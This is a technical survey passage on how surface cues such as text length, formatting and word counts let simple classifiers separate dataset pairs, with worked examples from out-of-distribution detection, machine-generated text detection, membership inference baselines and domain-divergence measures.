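A full bag of words captures length, style and topic together. To find out which of these separates a pair of datasets, a researcher can train the same logistic regression several times, each time on a different restricted set of features. The last column of the table shows where each version should score highly, judging from the standard datasets. These are expectations, not measured results.

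| Features | What a high score points to | Pair likely to score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | A difference in length | SST-2→20 Newsgroups, with average lengths of 19 and 289 |
| Rate of each punctuation mark | Sentence form, layout or cleaning | TREC-10→Multi30k, because nearly all TREC-10 texts are questions |
| Rate of each function word, such as "the", "of" or "you" | Genre and style | MNLI telephone conversations→government documents |
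| Rate of each content word, such as "film" or "orbit" | Topic | DBPedia Top-4→Rest |

Rates per word work better than counts here because counts would bring length back into every version. How to treat question words such as "what" and "who" needs to be decided in advance, because they are function words that, in TREC-10, also indicate the answer type the classifier has to predict.

The scores from such an audit can't be added together, because several cues can each separate a pair of datasets on their own. A high score for punctuation therefore shows that punctuation is sufficient to tell the datasets apart, not that it is necessary. To test whether a cue is necessary, researchers remove it from the texts and retrain the full classifier.

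Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, ran both kinds of test on a related problem. They examined ten sets of scientific texts that researchers use to test whether programs can tell human writing from machine writing. Their audit used 27 features, none of which recorded which words a text contained. The features included document length, average word length and rates of punctuation, digits and capital letters. Four described formatting: line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

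On one set of arXiv abstracts, the four formatting features alone gave an AUROC of 0.997. Length alone gave 0.503, which is chance level, so checking only length would have missed the problem. The formatting differed because the human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine-written ones were single blocks of text. Checking for a double space classified 99% of the texts correctly.

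When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting of the same abstracts, the macro F-score of the 27-feature classifier fell from 0.997 to 0.729. On a set of peer reviews, formatting alone gave an AUROC of 0.822, but standardising it lowered the full classifier's score by only 0.005. The other features could separate the reviews almost as well without it.

In two collections of abstracts, the human and machine texts had nearly identical formatting, yet a word-count classifier scored 0.99 or more on them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trace the difference partly to average word length, which they regard as a genuine feature of machine prose, unlike the line breaks, which come from how the files were processed. The equivalent distinction in OOD detection is between the topic of a newsgroup post and its e-mail header.

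A detector can use line breaks and double spaces as cues only if its tokenizer preserves them, as with SST-2's missing capitals. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them, and a RoBERTa detector trained on the arXiv abstracts scored 0.997, whereas DeBERTa-v3's tokenizer discards them, and a DeBERTa detector scored 0.711. An audit for a particular detector should therefore use the text after tokenization, or it may report a cue that the detector never receives.

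The RoBERTa result was also fragile. After training on the raw arXiv sets, RoBERTa scored 0.333 on each of the four benchmarks without the formatting cue, the same score a program would get by always giving the same answer.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then checked whether the audit predicts how a detector behaves. They gave machine-written texts the formatting of human ones, without changing a word, and counted how often this turned a correct classification into a wrong one. For one public detector, that rate closely followed the score of the 27-feature audit across the ten sets (rank correlation 0.94). It did not follow the score of the word-count classifier (−0.55, which could be chance with so few sets). Since they altered only formatting, the word-count score had little chance of predicting the result. The experiment still shows that an audit that takes little compute can identify the benchmarks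 on which a detector relies on formatting.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) compares C4 and FineWeb, two large and very similar collections of web pages for training language models. With the formatting unified, a bag-of-words classifier identified the right collection 63.45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two collections differ in vocabulary, but far less than IMDB and Yelp do.

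### Blind baselines in membership inference

Researchers have used these audits most thoroughly in work on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To test a method, they need texts that were in the training data ("members") and texts that were not ("non-members"). When they don't have a held-out part of the training data, they collect non-members separately, which creates the same problem as a different-source pair.

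*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight published evaluation sets with three kinds of blind attack, which never query the model. The first extracts dates from the text and guesses "member" if they are all early enough. The second is a bag-of-words classifier trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest. The third searches for words or short sequences that are common among members and rare among non-members.

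The table compares their best blind attack with the best published attack that queries a model. Where the table reports a detection rate, it is the share of members the attack catches when it wrongly flags 1% or 5% of non-members.

| Evaluation set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detection rate at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
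| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Detection rate at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Detection rate at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Detection rate at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Detection rate at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind attacks perform better on all eight, although three of the margins are so tiny that they are effectively ties. Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg set and the month-based arXiv sets, which were not public, so those comparisons are less exact.

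Small differences can help separate members from non-members. WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages after the start of 2023, and checking dates alone identifies 52.3% of members. In Gutenberg, a collection of old books, one clue was that links in the opening metadata ended in ".htm" for older uploads and ".html" for newer ones. Even without the formatting, the blind attack on Gutenberg identified 16.6% of members, close to the 18.8% identified by the best published attack.

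LAION-MI consists of image captions, and its creators matched members and non-members. But they machine-translated the non-members into English, so stray Russian letters appeared mostly among the members. A few texts were easy to identify even though the two groups matched on average.

In BookMIA, excerpts from the same book share character names, so a classifier could recognise a book from its training texts. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's texts in either the training set or the test set, the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. An oracle for 20 Newsgroups needs a similar precaution, because a random split could put a regular poster's address or signature in both sets.

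Das and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations can't show whether a model leaks its training data. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that a high score on these sets is no evidence of leakage, because a classifier that sees only the text can score higher. The blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't have, so beating an attack doesn't prove that the attack relied on the same cues.

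"Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models" recommends comparing every attack with strong blind baselines, or using models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. Comparing with a baseline means reporting the attack's margin over it alongside the raw score. On BookMIA, an attack with an AUROC of 0.88 is 0.38 above chance but 0.034 below a word-count classifier.

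### From criticism to routine check

Researchers have since used the blind attack to check new evaluation sets. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports training three text-only classifiers, including a neural network, on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members from a cleaned split of the Pile, a large public text collection. None found a signal distinguishing the two groups. Attacks that queried models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters didn't reach an AUROC significantly above 0.5 either.

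Benchmarks need an audit even when their datasets are described as a random split, because a word-count classifier can sometimes still tell them apart. In *Leak It* (2026), a bag-of-words classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.646 on MIMIR, whose members and non-members are meant to come from the same distribution, while a date check is close to chance at 0.556. The paper also reproduces the near-perfect separation of WikiMIA, with a bag-of-words AUROC of 0.970.

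*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) requires test settings to pass the audit, with thresholds fixed before any scoring. Six settings fail, with a text-only AUROC of about 0.95, because their members and non-members come from different corpora. Settings that use a single corpus score between 0.48 and 0.54, and the paper bases its main conclusions on those. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *When Routing Reveals Membership* that text-only classifiers stay near chance on the data they use to build their attack.

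The audit can also catch what a summary statistic misses. The creators of *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matched the vocabulary of members and non-members using an overlap measure, then ran a bag-of-words classifier in case the measure had missed something. Every domain came within 0.02 of an AUROC of 0.50. (Another overlap measure, the proxy A-distance, is calculated directly from the error of a classifier like this one.)

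Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, routinely report the margin between their method and a blind baseline. The method tests whether a whole dataset was in the training data of a model that makes predictions from tables. The baseline applies the same procedure to another model that never trained on the datasets being tested. For one model, the method reaches an AUROC of 0.994 and the baseline 0.689, a margin of about 0.31. For another, one version of the method scores 0.675, slightly below the baseline's 0.686, although 0.675 alone would suggest modest success.

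The margin over a baseline can also overstate a method's performance when the baseline falls below chance. In a harder version of their test, Wahdany and colleagues report 0.652 against a baseline of 0.442, a margin of 0.210, but the method is only 0.152 above chance (0.5). It is safer to subtract the larger of the baseline and 0.5.

### What a fair margin would be for OOD detection

The rule applies differently to membership inference and OOD detection. In membership inference, members and non-members should look alike, so the ideal blind score is 0.5 and a higher score means the test is flawed. In OOD detection, the ID and OOD texts are supposed to differ, so an oracle score of 0.5 would often mean there was little for a detector to find.

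Subtracting the oracle's score from a detector's score gives odd results. Perplexity's margin is −0.221 on IMDB→Yelp and −0.021 on SST-2→IMDB, while MSP's is +0.069 on News Top-5. Nearly every detector in the table would fail by this standard, mainly because the oracle was trained on labelled OOD texts and the detectors were not.

A fairer baseline would use only ID texts, as the detector does. It could flag a new text for having an unusual length or many words that are rare in the ID set. If this baseline scores 0.98 on a pair and a neural detector scores 0.99, the detector improves on surface cues by at most 0.01, even if an oracle trained on both datasets reaches 1.0.

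## Detectors built from length or word counts alone

A baseline fitted only to ID texts can use length and word counts. It can also use the total probability that a language model assigns to a text, which mostly reflects length.

### Length as a score

The simplest such detector uses a text's word count as the abnormality score, so longer texts score as more abnormal. Its AUROC is the probability that a random OOD text is longer than a random ID text.

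Most collections contain many fairly short texts and a few very long ones. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, usually describes this reasonably well. Suppose log-length has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in the ID set, and μ₂ and σ₂ in the OOD set. If we pick one text from each set at random, the difference between their log-lengths also follows a bell curve, with mean μ₂ − μ₁ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The OOD text is longer whenever that difference is above zero, so

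AUROC = Φ( (μ₂ − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. Someone who already knows which set is longer can choose the direction of the score to suit. The numerator then becomes |μ₁ − μ₂|, and the AUROC can't fall below 0.5.

The average lengths listed by Chen and colleagues are enough for rough estimates if we treat each average as a median, whose logarithm is μ. They don't report how much lengths vary, so we assume σ = 0.6 for SST-2, 0.9 for 20 Newsgroups and 0.4 for SNLI. With a median of 19 words, σ = 0.6 puts about two-thirds of SST-2 reviews between 10 and 35 words. With a median of 289 words, σ = 0.9 puts about two-thirds of newsgroup posts between 117 and 711 words.

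For SST-2→20 Newsgroups, the log-lengths differ by ln(289/19) = 2.72 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.81) = 1.08, so the AUROC is Φ(2.52), or about 0.99. For SST-2→SNLI, the difference is ln(21/19) = 0.10 and the combined spread is 0.72, so the AUROC is Φ(0.14), or about 0.56.

Treating averages as medians introduces an error, because a few long texts pull the average of a log-normal distribution above its median by a factor of exp(σ²/2). Correcting for this leaves the newsgroup estimate at 0.99 and raises the SNLI estimate to 0.61. The spreads matter more when the paired datasets have similar lengths than when their lengths differ as much as those of film reviews and newsgroup posts.

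In practice, a developer would set the threshold from SST-2 alone. A threshold that accepts 95% of its reviews accepts anything up to about 51 words, and under the same assumptions only about 3% of newsgroup posts are that short. With log-length standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, any pair whose typical lengths differ by a factor of ten gets an AUROC of about 0.98, if the detector correctly assumes whether out-of-distribution texts are longer or shorter. Twelve of the suite's 26 pairs differ by more than that.

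On SST-2→20 Newsgroups, the averaged embedding of Chen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.9999, clearly above the estimate for counting words. Their standard embedding was not clearly above that estimate, and neither were three partial versions of the average. Averaging only the last layer's token vectors gave 0.932, combining the special token's vectors from all layers gave 0.943, and averaging all tokens in the first and last layers gave 0.987.

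Length is much less useful for telling same-source pairs apart. With a spread of 0.5 on both sides, a length score reaches about 0.52 on the News Category split (average lengths 30 and 29) and 0.57 on CLINC150 (8 and 9). The standard Mahalanobis detector scores 0.976 on CLINC150, so it must be using something other than length.

### When the unfamiliar texts are shorter

A rule that treats long texts as abnormal fails when the OOD texts are the shorter ones. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID set and SST-2 as the OOD set, the rule gives an AUROC of about 0.01. Length still separates the two sets almost perfectly, but the rule accepts the SST-2 film reviews and flags the newsgroup posts.

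Flipping the score would fix this pair and break the other one. A developer who has only ID texts doesn't know which flip is needed. A two-sided rule avoids the choice by measuring how far a text's length L is from the typical ID length in either direction:

s(x) = |ln L − μ₁| / σ₁.

When the ID and OOD sets have the same spread in log-length, the AUROC of the two-sided rule follows from the one-sided AUROC, p. Let Z and U be the standardised log-lengths of an ID text and an OOD text, both measured from the ID mean. The OOD text gets the higher score when |U| > |Z|, which happens exactly when U − Z and U + Z have the same sign. With equal spreads, these two quantities are independent and each is positive with probability p, so the two-sided AUROC is p² + (1 − p)². A one-sided AUROC of 0.99 or 0.01 becomes 0.98, so the two-sided rule loses very little AUROC on pairs with a large length difference.

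When the spreads differ, U − Z and U + Z are correlated, so the calculation needs a two-dimensional bell curve. The table uses the same assumed spreads as before.

| Pair (ID→OOD) | Longer is more abnormal | Unusual length in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2→20 Newsgroups | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 Newsgroups→SST-2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| SST-2→SNLI | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| SNLI→SST-2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The two-sided rule fixes the problem with the newsgroup pair but does worse than chance on SST-2→SNLI. SNLI lengths have almost the same centre as SST-2 lengths and are assumed to vary less, so a typical SNLI text is closer to the SST-2 median than a typical SST-2 review is. When the two sets swap roles, the rule does somewhat better than chance because the set to detect, SST-2, has the more variable lengths.

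*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows that more elaborate distance scores can fail in the same way. Its detector summarises how the internal representations of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, change from layer to layer, and flags texts whose summaries are far from those of normal texts. The experiment used tweets, with hate speech as the OOD class. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 using these features, while the distance score was below chance, at 0.444, on the same features and texts. The two classes were balanced by length, so length doesn't explain the reversal.

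Saghir explains it by splitting the average squared distance of a group from the ID reference into two terms:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre from the reference)² + (spread of the group around its own centre).

The hate-speech tweets' centre was farther from the reference, but the tweets were so tightly clustered that their average distance was smaller. The same calculation applies to the two-sided length rule on SST-2→SNLI. SNLI's centre contributes 0.03 and its spread 0.44, giving an average of 0.47, compared with 1 for SST-2's own reviews.

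To test whether spread drives the ranking, Saghir moved the OOD points away from or towards their own centre until the OOD and ID groups had equal spread. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic chat messages. On spam, where the OOD group had been more spread out, it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment requires knowing which texts are OOD, so it can be used for diagnosis but not to repair a detector in use.

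An AUROC far below 0.5 still means that the features separate the two groups, and reversing the score would raise it above 0.5. Saghir points out that choosing the direction from labelled validation data makes a method semi-supervised, and that choosing it from the test labels measures only how separable the classes are. An experimenter using a length baseline therefore also has to fix its direction in advance, or use the two-sided version, which will sometimes rank texts backwards.

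### Total log-probability and perplexity

A language model can unintentionally act as a length detector. In an appendix to *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues score texts by their total log-probability, log p(x) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and treat a low total as abnormal. With IMDB as the ID set and SST-2 as the OOD set, the AUROC was close to 0. FAR95 was close to 100%, so the detector flagged almost every IMDB review.

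They suspect that length is responsible, and simple arithmetic supports this. Every additional word has a probability below one, so it lowers the text's total probability. Suppose a language model gives each word an average surprise (the negative of its log-probability) of 4. An IMDB review of 230 words then has a total surprise of 920, and an SST-2 review of 19 words has 76. To look more abnormal than the IMDB review, the SST-2 review would need an average surprise above 48 per word, which is higher than any ordinary English sentence has and means a probability of about 10⁻²¹ for each word.

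Perplexity divides the total by the number of tokens, so both reviews in this example would get the same score. On the same dataset pair, it reaches an AUROC of 0.969 and a FAR95 of 17%.

If SST-2 had been the ID set and IMDB the OOD set, total log-probability would almost certainly have scored close to 1.0, again because IMDB's texts are longer, and would have looked like an excellent detector of unfamiliar text. The failure was easy to notice only because the ID texts happened to be the longer ones.

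Surface features can still affect perplexity despite the averaging. Arora and colleagues also tested it on MNLI sentence pairs to which other researchers had added "and true is true" five times. The changed texts are longer and plainly odd, and the word-count oracle separates them from the originals perfectly. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.196, far below chance.

Language models predict repeated words easily, so repetition lowers a text's average surprise per word. Suppose a 40-word text has an average surprise of 4, for a total of 160. Adding 20 repetitive words with a surprise of 0.5 each raises the total to 170 but lowers the average to 2.8. The altered text is then slightly more abnormal than the original by total log-probability, but much more normal by perplexity. Pairs of sentences that share most of their words cause the same problem. On MNLI-style examples built around antonyms, perplexity's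 AUROC was 0.045.

### Similarity to the average ID text

Chiang and Lee tested a detector that uses only word counts and only ID data. They represent each text by TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count in the text by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer ID training texts. They compute these weights from 4,000 training texts per class, scale every vector to unit length, and average the training vectors. The score of a new text is the cosine similarity between its vector and this average, with 1 for identical word proportions and 0 for no words in common. A low score should indicate an unfamiliar text.

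Plots of the similarities for 500 texts of each kind show three different outcomes, though no AUROC was reported. For most pairs, including IMDB→SST-2, the OOD texts are much less similar to the average than new ID texts are, and the detector works. With AG-News, a set of short news items in four subject classes, as the ID set and IMDB as the OOD set, the order reverses, and film reviews can be more similar to the average than new news items are. For SST-2→AG-News, the two groups are indistinguishable.

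Text length may explain much of this pattern, though Chiang and Lee don't discuss this. Scaling vectors to unit length removes the direct effect of having more words, but a long text still covers more of the usual vocabulary, and its word proportions are closer to any average.

Suppose ID texts draw their words evenly from a vocabulary of 100, and rare words get no extra weight. A 20-word ID text contains at most a fifth of the vocabulary, so its similarity to the average is about 0.41. A 200-word OOD text that takes half its words from this vocabulary and half from 100 other words scores about 0.50. The detector would score the OOD text as more normal, although half its words are unfamiliar. This could happen with IMDB reviews and short news items. For SST-2→AG-News, the news items' unfamiliar words might lower their similarity about as much as their greater length raises it.

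Chiang and Lee conclude that separating texts by input features is "undoubtedly a bad idea", for two reasons. In OOD detection, nobody can say whether high or low similarity should count as abnormal without knowing the OOD set. They also wanted to detect adversarial texts, in which an attacker swaps some words for synonyms to make the classifier fail, and these have nearly the same word counts as the originals.

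That objection to this score is sound, but it doesn't apply to all input features. A two-sided version, which also flags texts that are unusually similar to the average, might fix the AG-News→IMDB case, as it does for length, but it would still fail on SST-2→AG-News. They also tried comparing each text with its most similar training text instead of the average, and found this mostly worse.

Another option would be a unigram model, which estimates how often each word occurs in the ID set and scores a new text by the average surprise of its words. This amounts to perplexity without word order. It would avoid the length effect in the example above, because averaging over words doesn't favour texts that cover more of the vocabulary. It would probably share perplexity's weakness on texts that repeat common words.

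### Unfamiliar texts stand out in the first layers

In the same paper, Chiang and Lee compute what is essentially the Mahalanobis score for the texts at each of the twelve layers of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers.

OOD texts were already easy to distinguish at the first layer. The second layer separated every pair of datasets best, with AUROCs of about 0.85 or higher. Adversarial texts, by contrast, looked like ID texts until about the tenth layer, then abruptly became abnormal.

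The table compares the TF-IDF results with the second-layer AUROC on the same pairs. In this experiment, the detector had to separate OOD texts from a mixture of ID and adversarial texts.

| Pair (ID→OOD) | TF-IDF similarity of OOD texts | Second layer, BERT | Second layer, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB→SST-2 | Much lower than ID texts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AG-News→IMDB | Can be higher than ID texts | 0.93 | 0.99 |
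| SST-2→AG-News | About the same as ID texts | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The second-layer score does well on all three pairs, including the two on which TF-IDF similarity fails. This may be partly because the score treats a text as abnormal if it lies far from the ID class means in any direction. Embeddings also contain information that a single similarity score loses, such as position and some context.

A result this early in the network suggests that surface differences are enough to detect these OOD sets. The first layers of a transformer mostly represent which words a text contains and their positions, with little of the processing that combines them into meaning. Chiang and Lee removed line-break tags to stop the model from using them, which rules out markup as the cue but leaves length and vocabulary. The evidence is indirect because they didn't test which property the second layer responds to.

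When a classifier is trained on IMDB, its representations of SST-2 and Yelp reviews become more similar to those of the ID texts in deeper layers, while AG-News items stay clearly apart. SST-2 and Yelp share IMDB's sentiment classes, but AG-News doesn't. The classifier may be discarding differences that don't matter for sentiment. If so, the later layers give lower detection scores on SST-2 and Yelp because they ignore background shift. A developer who wants to flag only texts from unknown classes might prefer that behaviour, even though it lowers the benchmark scores.

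### Text anomaly benchmarks without a word-count detector

Running a TF-IDF detector on the same data as detectors that use neural embeddings would directly show how much the embeddings add. Two recent benchmarks for text anomaly detection could have made this comparison. In this task, which is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, a detector learns what is normal from a collection of mostly normal texts and then flags the exceptions.

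*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines eight embedding models with eight standard detectors on six datasets of spam, fake news and offensive language. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compares 33 embeddings per dataset, from the older models GloVe and BERT to large language models. Neither paper reports a score for TF-IDF, which both mention only as an early way of representing text.

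Some of Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a detector based on length or word counts might have been competitive on certain tasks. On e-mail spam, they get an AUROC of 0.963 with MiniLM, a small embedding model, and 0.964 with OpenAI's largest. They attribute these scores to surface patterns such as web addresses, nonsense text and repetition, and note that the choice of embedding makes little difference. They also left the texts unprocessed because any symbol might help to identify an anomaly, so any formatting differences between spam and ordinary mail remain. The best combination reaches only 0.642 on hate speech and 0.559 on a set of offensive tweets.

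Xiao and Fan find that simple detectors, such as nearest-neighbour distance, do as well as deep-learning methods when both use embeddings from large language models. In their experiments, the quality of the embedding matters more than the detector. Of the embeddings they test, GloVe is the closest to a word-count method, because it gives each word the same vector in every context, and averaging those vectors discards word order. But GloVe learns its vectors from a large outside corpus, so "film" and "movie" can have similar vectors, whereas a word counter fitted only to ID texts cannot capture that similarity.

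Their comparison with six earlier benchmarks has a column for early language models but none for word counts. Running the same nearest-neighbour detector on TF-IDF vectors would add one with little compute, and on the spam datasets it would directly test the surface-pattern explanation.

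## Measures of overlap between the two datasets

Researchers can also measure how similar two datasets are to estimate, without running a detector, how easy they are to tell apart. Most of these measures come from work on domain adaptation, which tries to make a model trained on one kind of text work on another. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) survey these measures and test twelve of them in *Domain Divergences*. Some compare word frequencies, some use the error rate of a classifier, and some compare embeddings.

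### Shared vocabulary

The simplest measure takes the most frequent words in each dataset, often 10,000 after removing stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and counts how many appear on both lists. If V_ID and V_OOD are the two lists,

overlap = |V_ID ∩ V_OOD| / |V_OOD|.

Kashyap and colleagues note that in 2020 Gururangan and colleagues used vocabulary overlap to judge how much a language model would gain from further training on text from a particular field.

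The overlap between two word lists is the same in both directions if the lists have the same length, but some standard test sets are too small to fill a 10,000-word list. The 500 test questions in TREC-10 average 10 words each, or about 5,000 words in total. If they contained 2,000 different words, 1,600 of which were also on a 10,000-word list from 20 Newsgroups, the overlap would be 80% with TREC-10 as the OOD set and 16% with 20 Newsgroups as the OOD set. Cutting both lists to the same length removes this difference.

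The vocabularies of two random halves of the same dataset won't overlap completely, because their rarer words will differ by chance. The overlap between two such halves is therefore a better reference point than 100%.

Vocabulary overlap doesn't depend on text length or layout. SST-2 and IMDB probably share most of their frequent words, since both consist of film reviews, but a word-count oracle separates them perfectly. Vocabulary overlap also counts a word as shared even if it is near the top of one dataset's frequency list and near the bottom of the other's. Removing stop words discards evidence of style. Many stop-word lists include "what" and "who", so removing these words would hide most of the signs that TREC-10 consists of questions.

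### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence takes word frequencies into account. Let P(w) be the share of all words in the ID set that are the word w, let Q(w) be the same share for the OOD set, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w)).

The result is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 bit when the two sets have no words in common. The table shows the calculation for a vocabulary of three words.

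| Word | P | Q | M | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.368 | −0.158 |
| "good" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "file" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.158 | 0.368 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The average of the two sums is 0.21 bits. The vocabulary overlap is 100%, because both datasets use all three words.

Two datasets with a value of 0.21, on a scale that ends at 1, can still be easy to tell apart, because the value describes a single word and evidence adds up over the many words in a text. If someone tosses a coin to choose a dataset and then draws one word from it, the word gives 0.21 bits of information, on average, about which dataset it came from. Suppose a classifier scores each text by its count of "file" minus its count of "film". Its AUROC is 0.78 for one-word texts and above 0.99 for ten-word texts whose words are drawn independently.

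Dataset pairs with the same divergence can therefore be easy or hard to separate, depending on how long the texts are. Words in real texts are not independent, so the evidence builds up more slowly than in this example, but a 289-word newsgroup post still gives a classifier much more evidence than a 10-word question.

Small samples make the divergence between the two datasets' word frequencies look larger than it is, because each sample misses different rare words. Pooling all the texts also lets a few very long posts dominate the frequencies. The divergence stays the same if words are shuffled within a text or moved between texts in the same dataset.

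### Proxy A-distance

The proxy A-distance comes from training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and measuring its error rate ε on texts held out from training:

PAD = 2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that guesses at random has an error rate of 50%, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives 2. An error rate of 0.5% gives 1.98, and one of 28% gives 0.88. Kashyap and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, so their values run from 0 to 1.

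If the classifier uses word counts, this measure is the oracle audit with an error rate in place of the AUROC. Unlike the AUROC, the error rate depends on the proportion of texts from each dataset. TREC-10 has 500 test texts and IMDB has 25,000, so a program that always answers "IMDB" is wrong only 2% of the time, and the formula gives it a distance of 1.92. Kashyap and colleagues avoid this by sampling equal numbers of texts from both domains. Their classifier, DistilBERT, is a small version of BERT that can use word order as well as vocabulary.

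The measure responds to any difference the classifier can learn, including length and formatting, so it is the most sensitive of these measures to shortcuts. However, it doesn't identify which cue the classifier used. It also barely distinguishes between very easy pairs, since classifier error rates of 1% and 0.1% give values of 1.96 and 1.996.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The remaining measures compare embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that says how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

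MMD² = (average similarity within ID) + (average similarity within OOD) − 2 × (average similarity between ID and OOD).

If the averages are 0.6 within the ID set, 0.7 within the OOD set and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.5. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no trained classifier, but it depends on the embedding model and the kernel. If the kernel's bandwidth σ is very large, every pair of texts gets nearly the same similarity and MMD shrinks towards zero. An embedding model that preserves little information about length can produce a small MMD even when one dataset's texts are ten times as long as the other's. A large MMD could come from differences in topic, style or length.

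### ID-OOD separability

Uppaal and colleagues measure how much farther OOD texts lie from the ID classes than ID texts do. They scale each embedding z to unit length and find the class whose mean embedding μ_j is closest:

separability = average over OOD texts of max_j (z · μ_j) − average over ID texts of max_j (z · μ_j).

This formula gives a negative value when the OOD texts are farther from the class means than the ID texts, because z · μ_j measures similarity. The paper instead reports separability as an angle in degrees, where a larger positive value means a wider gap. If ID texts lie 20° from their closest class mean on average and OOD texts lie 45° from theirs, the separability is 25°.

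The table shows their values for RoBERTa fine-tuned on each ID set with the standard classification loss.

| Pair (ID→OOD) | Type | After 1 epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups→RTE | Different source, different classes | 26.6° | 29.7° |
| IMDB→SST-2 | Different source, same classes | 8.4° | 15.8° |
| News Category, split by class | Same source, different classes | 13.3° | 22.2° |

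Before fine-tuning, the separability of the News Category split was only 0.138°. The pretrained model had not been trained to place news about different subjects far apart. Fine-tuning then trained it to separate the in-distribution classes.

Word counts separate IMDB→SST-2 perfectly, but it has the lowest separability of the three pairs after fine-tuning, probably because the classifier discards differences that don't matter for sentiment, as it seemed to do in Chiang and Lee's experiments. Separability therefore depends on which differences the classifier's embeddings preserve, and a low value doesn't mean the texts are alike.

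Angles are also hard to compare between models. Newsgroup posts lie 4.3° from their class mean on average in the pretrained model and 19.6° after one epoch of fine-tuning, so a gap of 5° would be large before fine-tuning but small after it.

The measure also does not account for how much the distances vary within each group. Between the first and tenth epochs of training on IMDB, the separability of IMDB→SST-2 nearly doubled, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.951 to 0.893.

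### Which measures track a loss of accuracy

Kashyap and colleagues tested how well the twelve measures predict the drop in a model's performance on a new domain. They trained DistilBERT on one domain and tested it on others, in 130 combinations across three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names in text, and classifying the sentiment of reviews. The table shows how strongly six of the measures correlate with the drop. Vocabulary overlap has negative correlations because it measures similarity, while the others measure difference.

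| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

No measure is best on all three tasks. Simple word-based measures do well, especially on sentiment, where Jensen-Shannon divergence has a correlation of 0.709 with the drop and so accounts for about half of its variation. Changing the kernel moves MMD from one of the weakest measures for names to the strongest. Kashyap and colleagues recommend the proxy A-distance when there are enough texts to train a classifier, and Jensen-Shannon divergence as a strong baseline that is easy to compute.

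They also question whether a dataset is a sensible unit to measure. They compared each text's average distance to texts in its own dataset with its average distance to texts in the nearest other dataset. With most measures, the two distances were about equal or the other dataset was slightly closer. This is consistent with the high scores of trained classifiers, which can put all their weight on the few features that differ, while a plain distance counts every feature.

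*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) notes that performance may drop partly because the new domain is harder for any model. It therefore also compares the transferred model with one trained on the new domain. Jensen-Shannon divergence predicts the gap between these two models better than it predicts the drop in performance, and its correlations are stronger when the shift is more severe.

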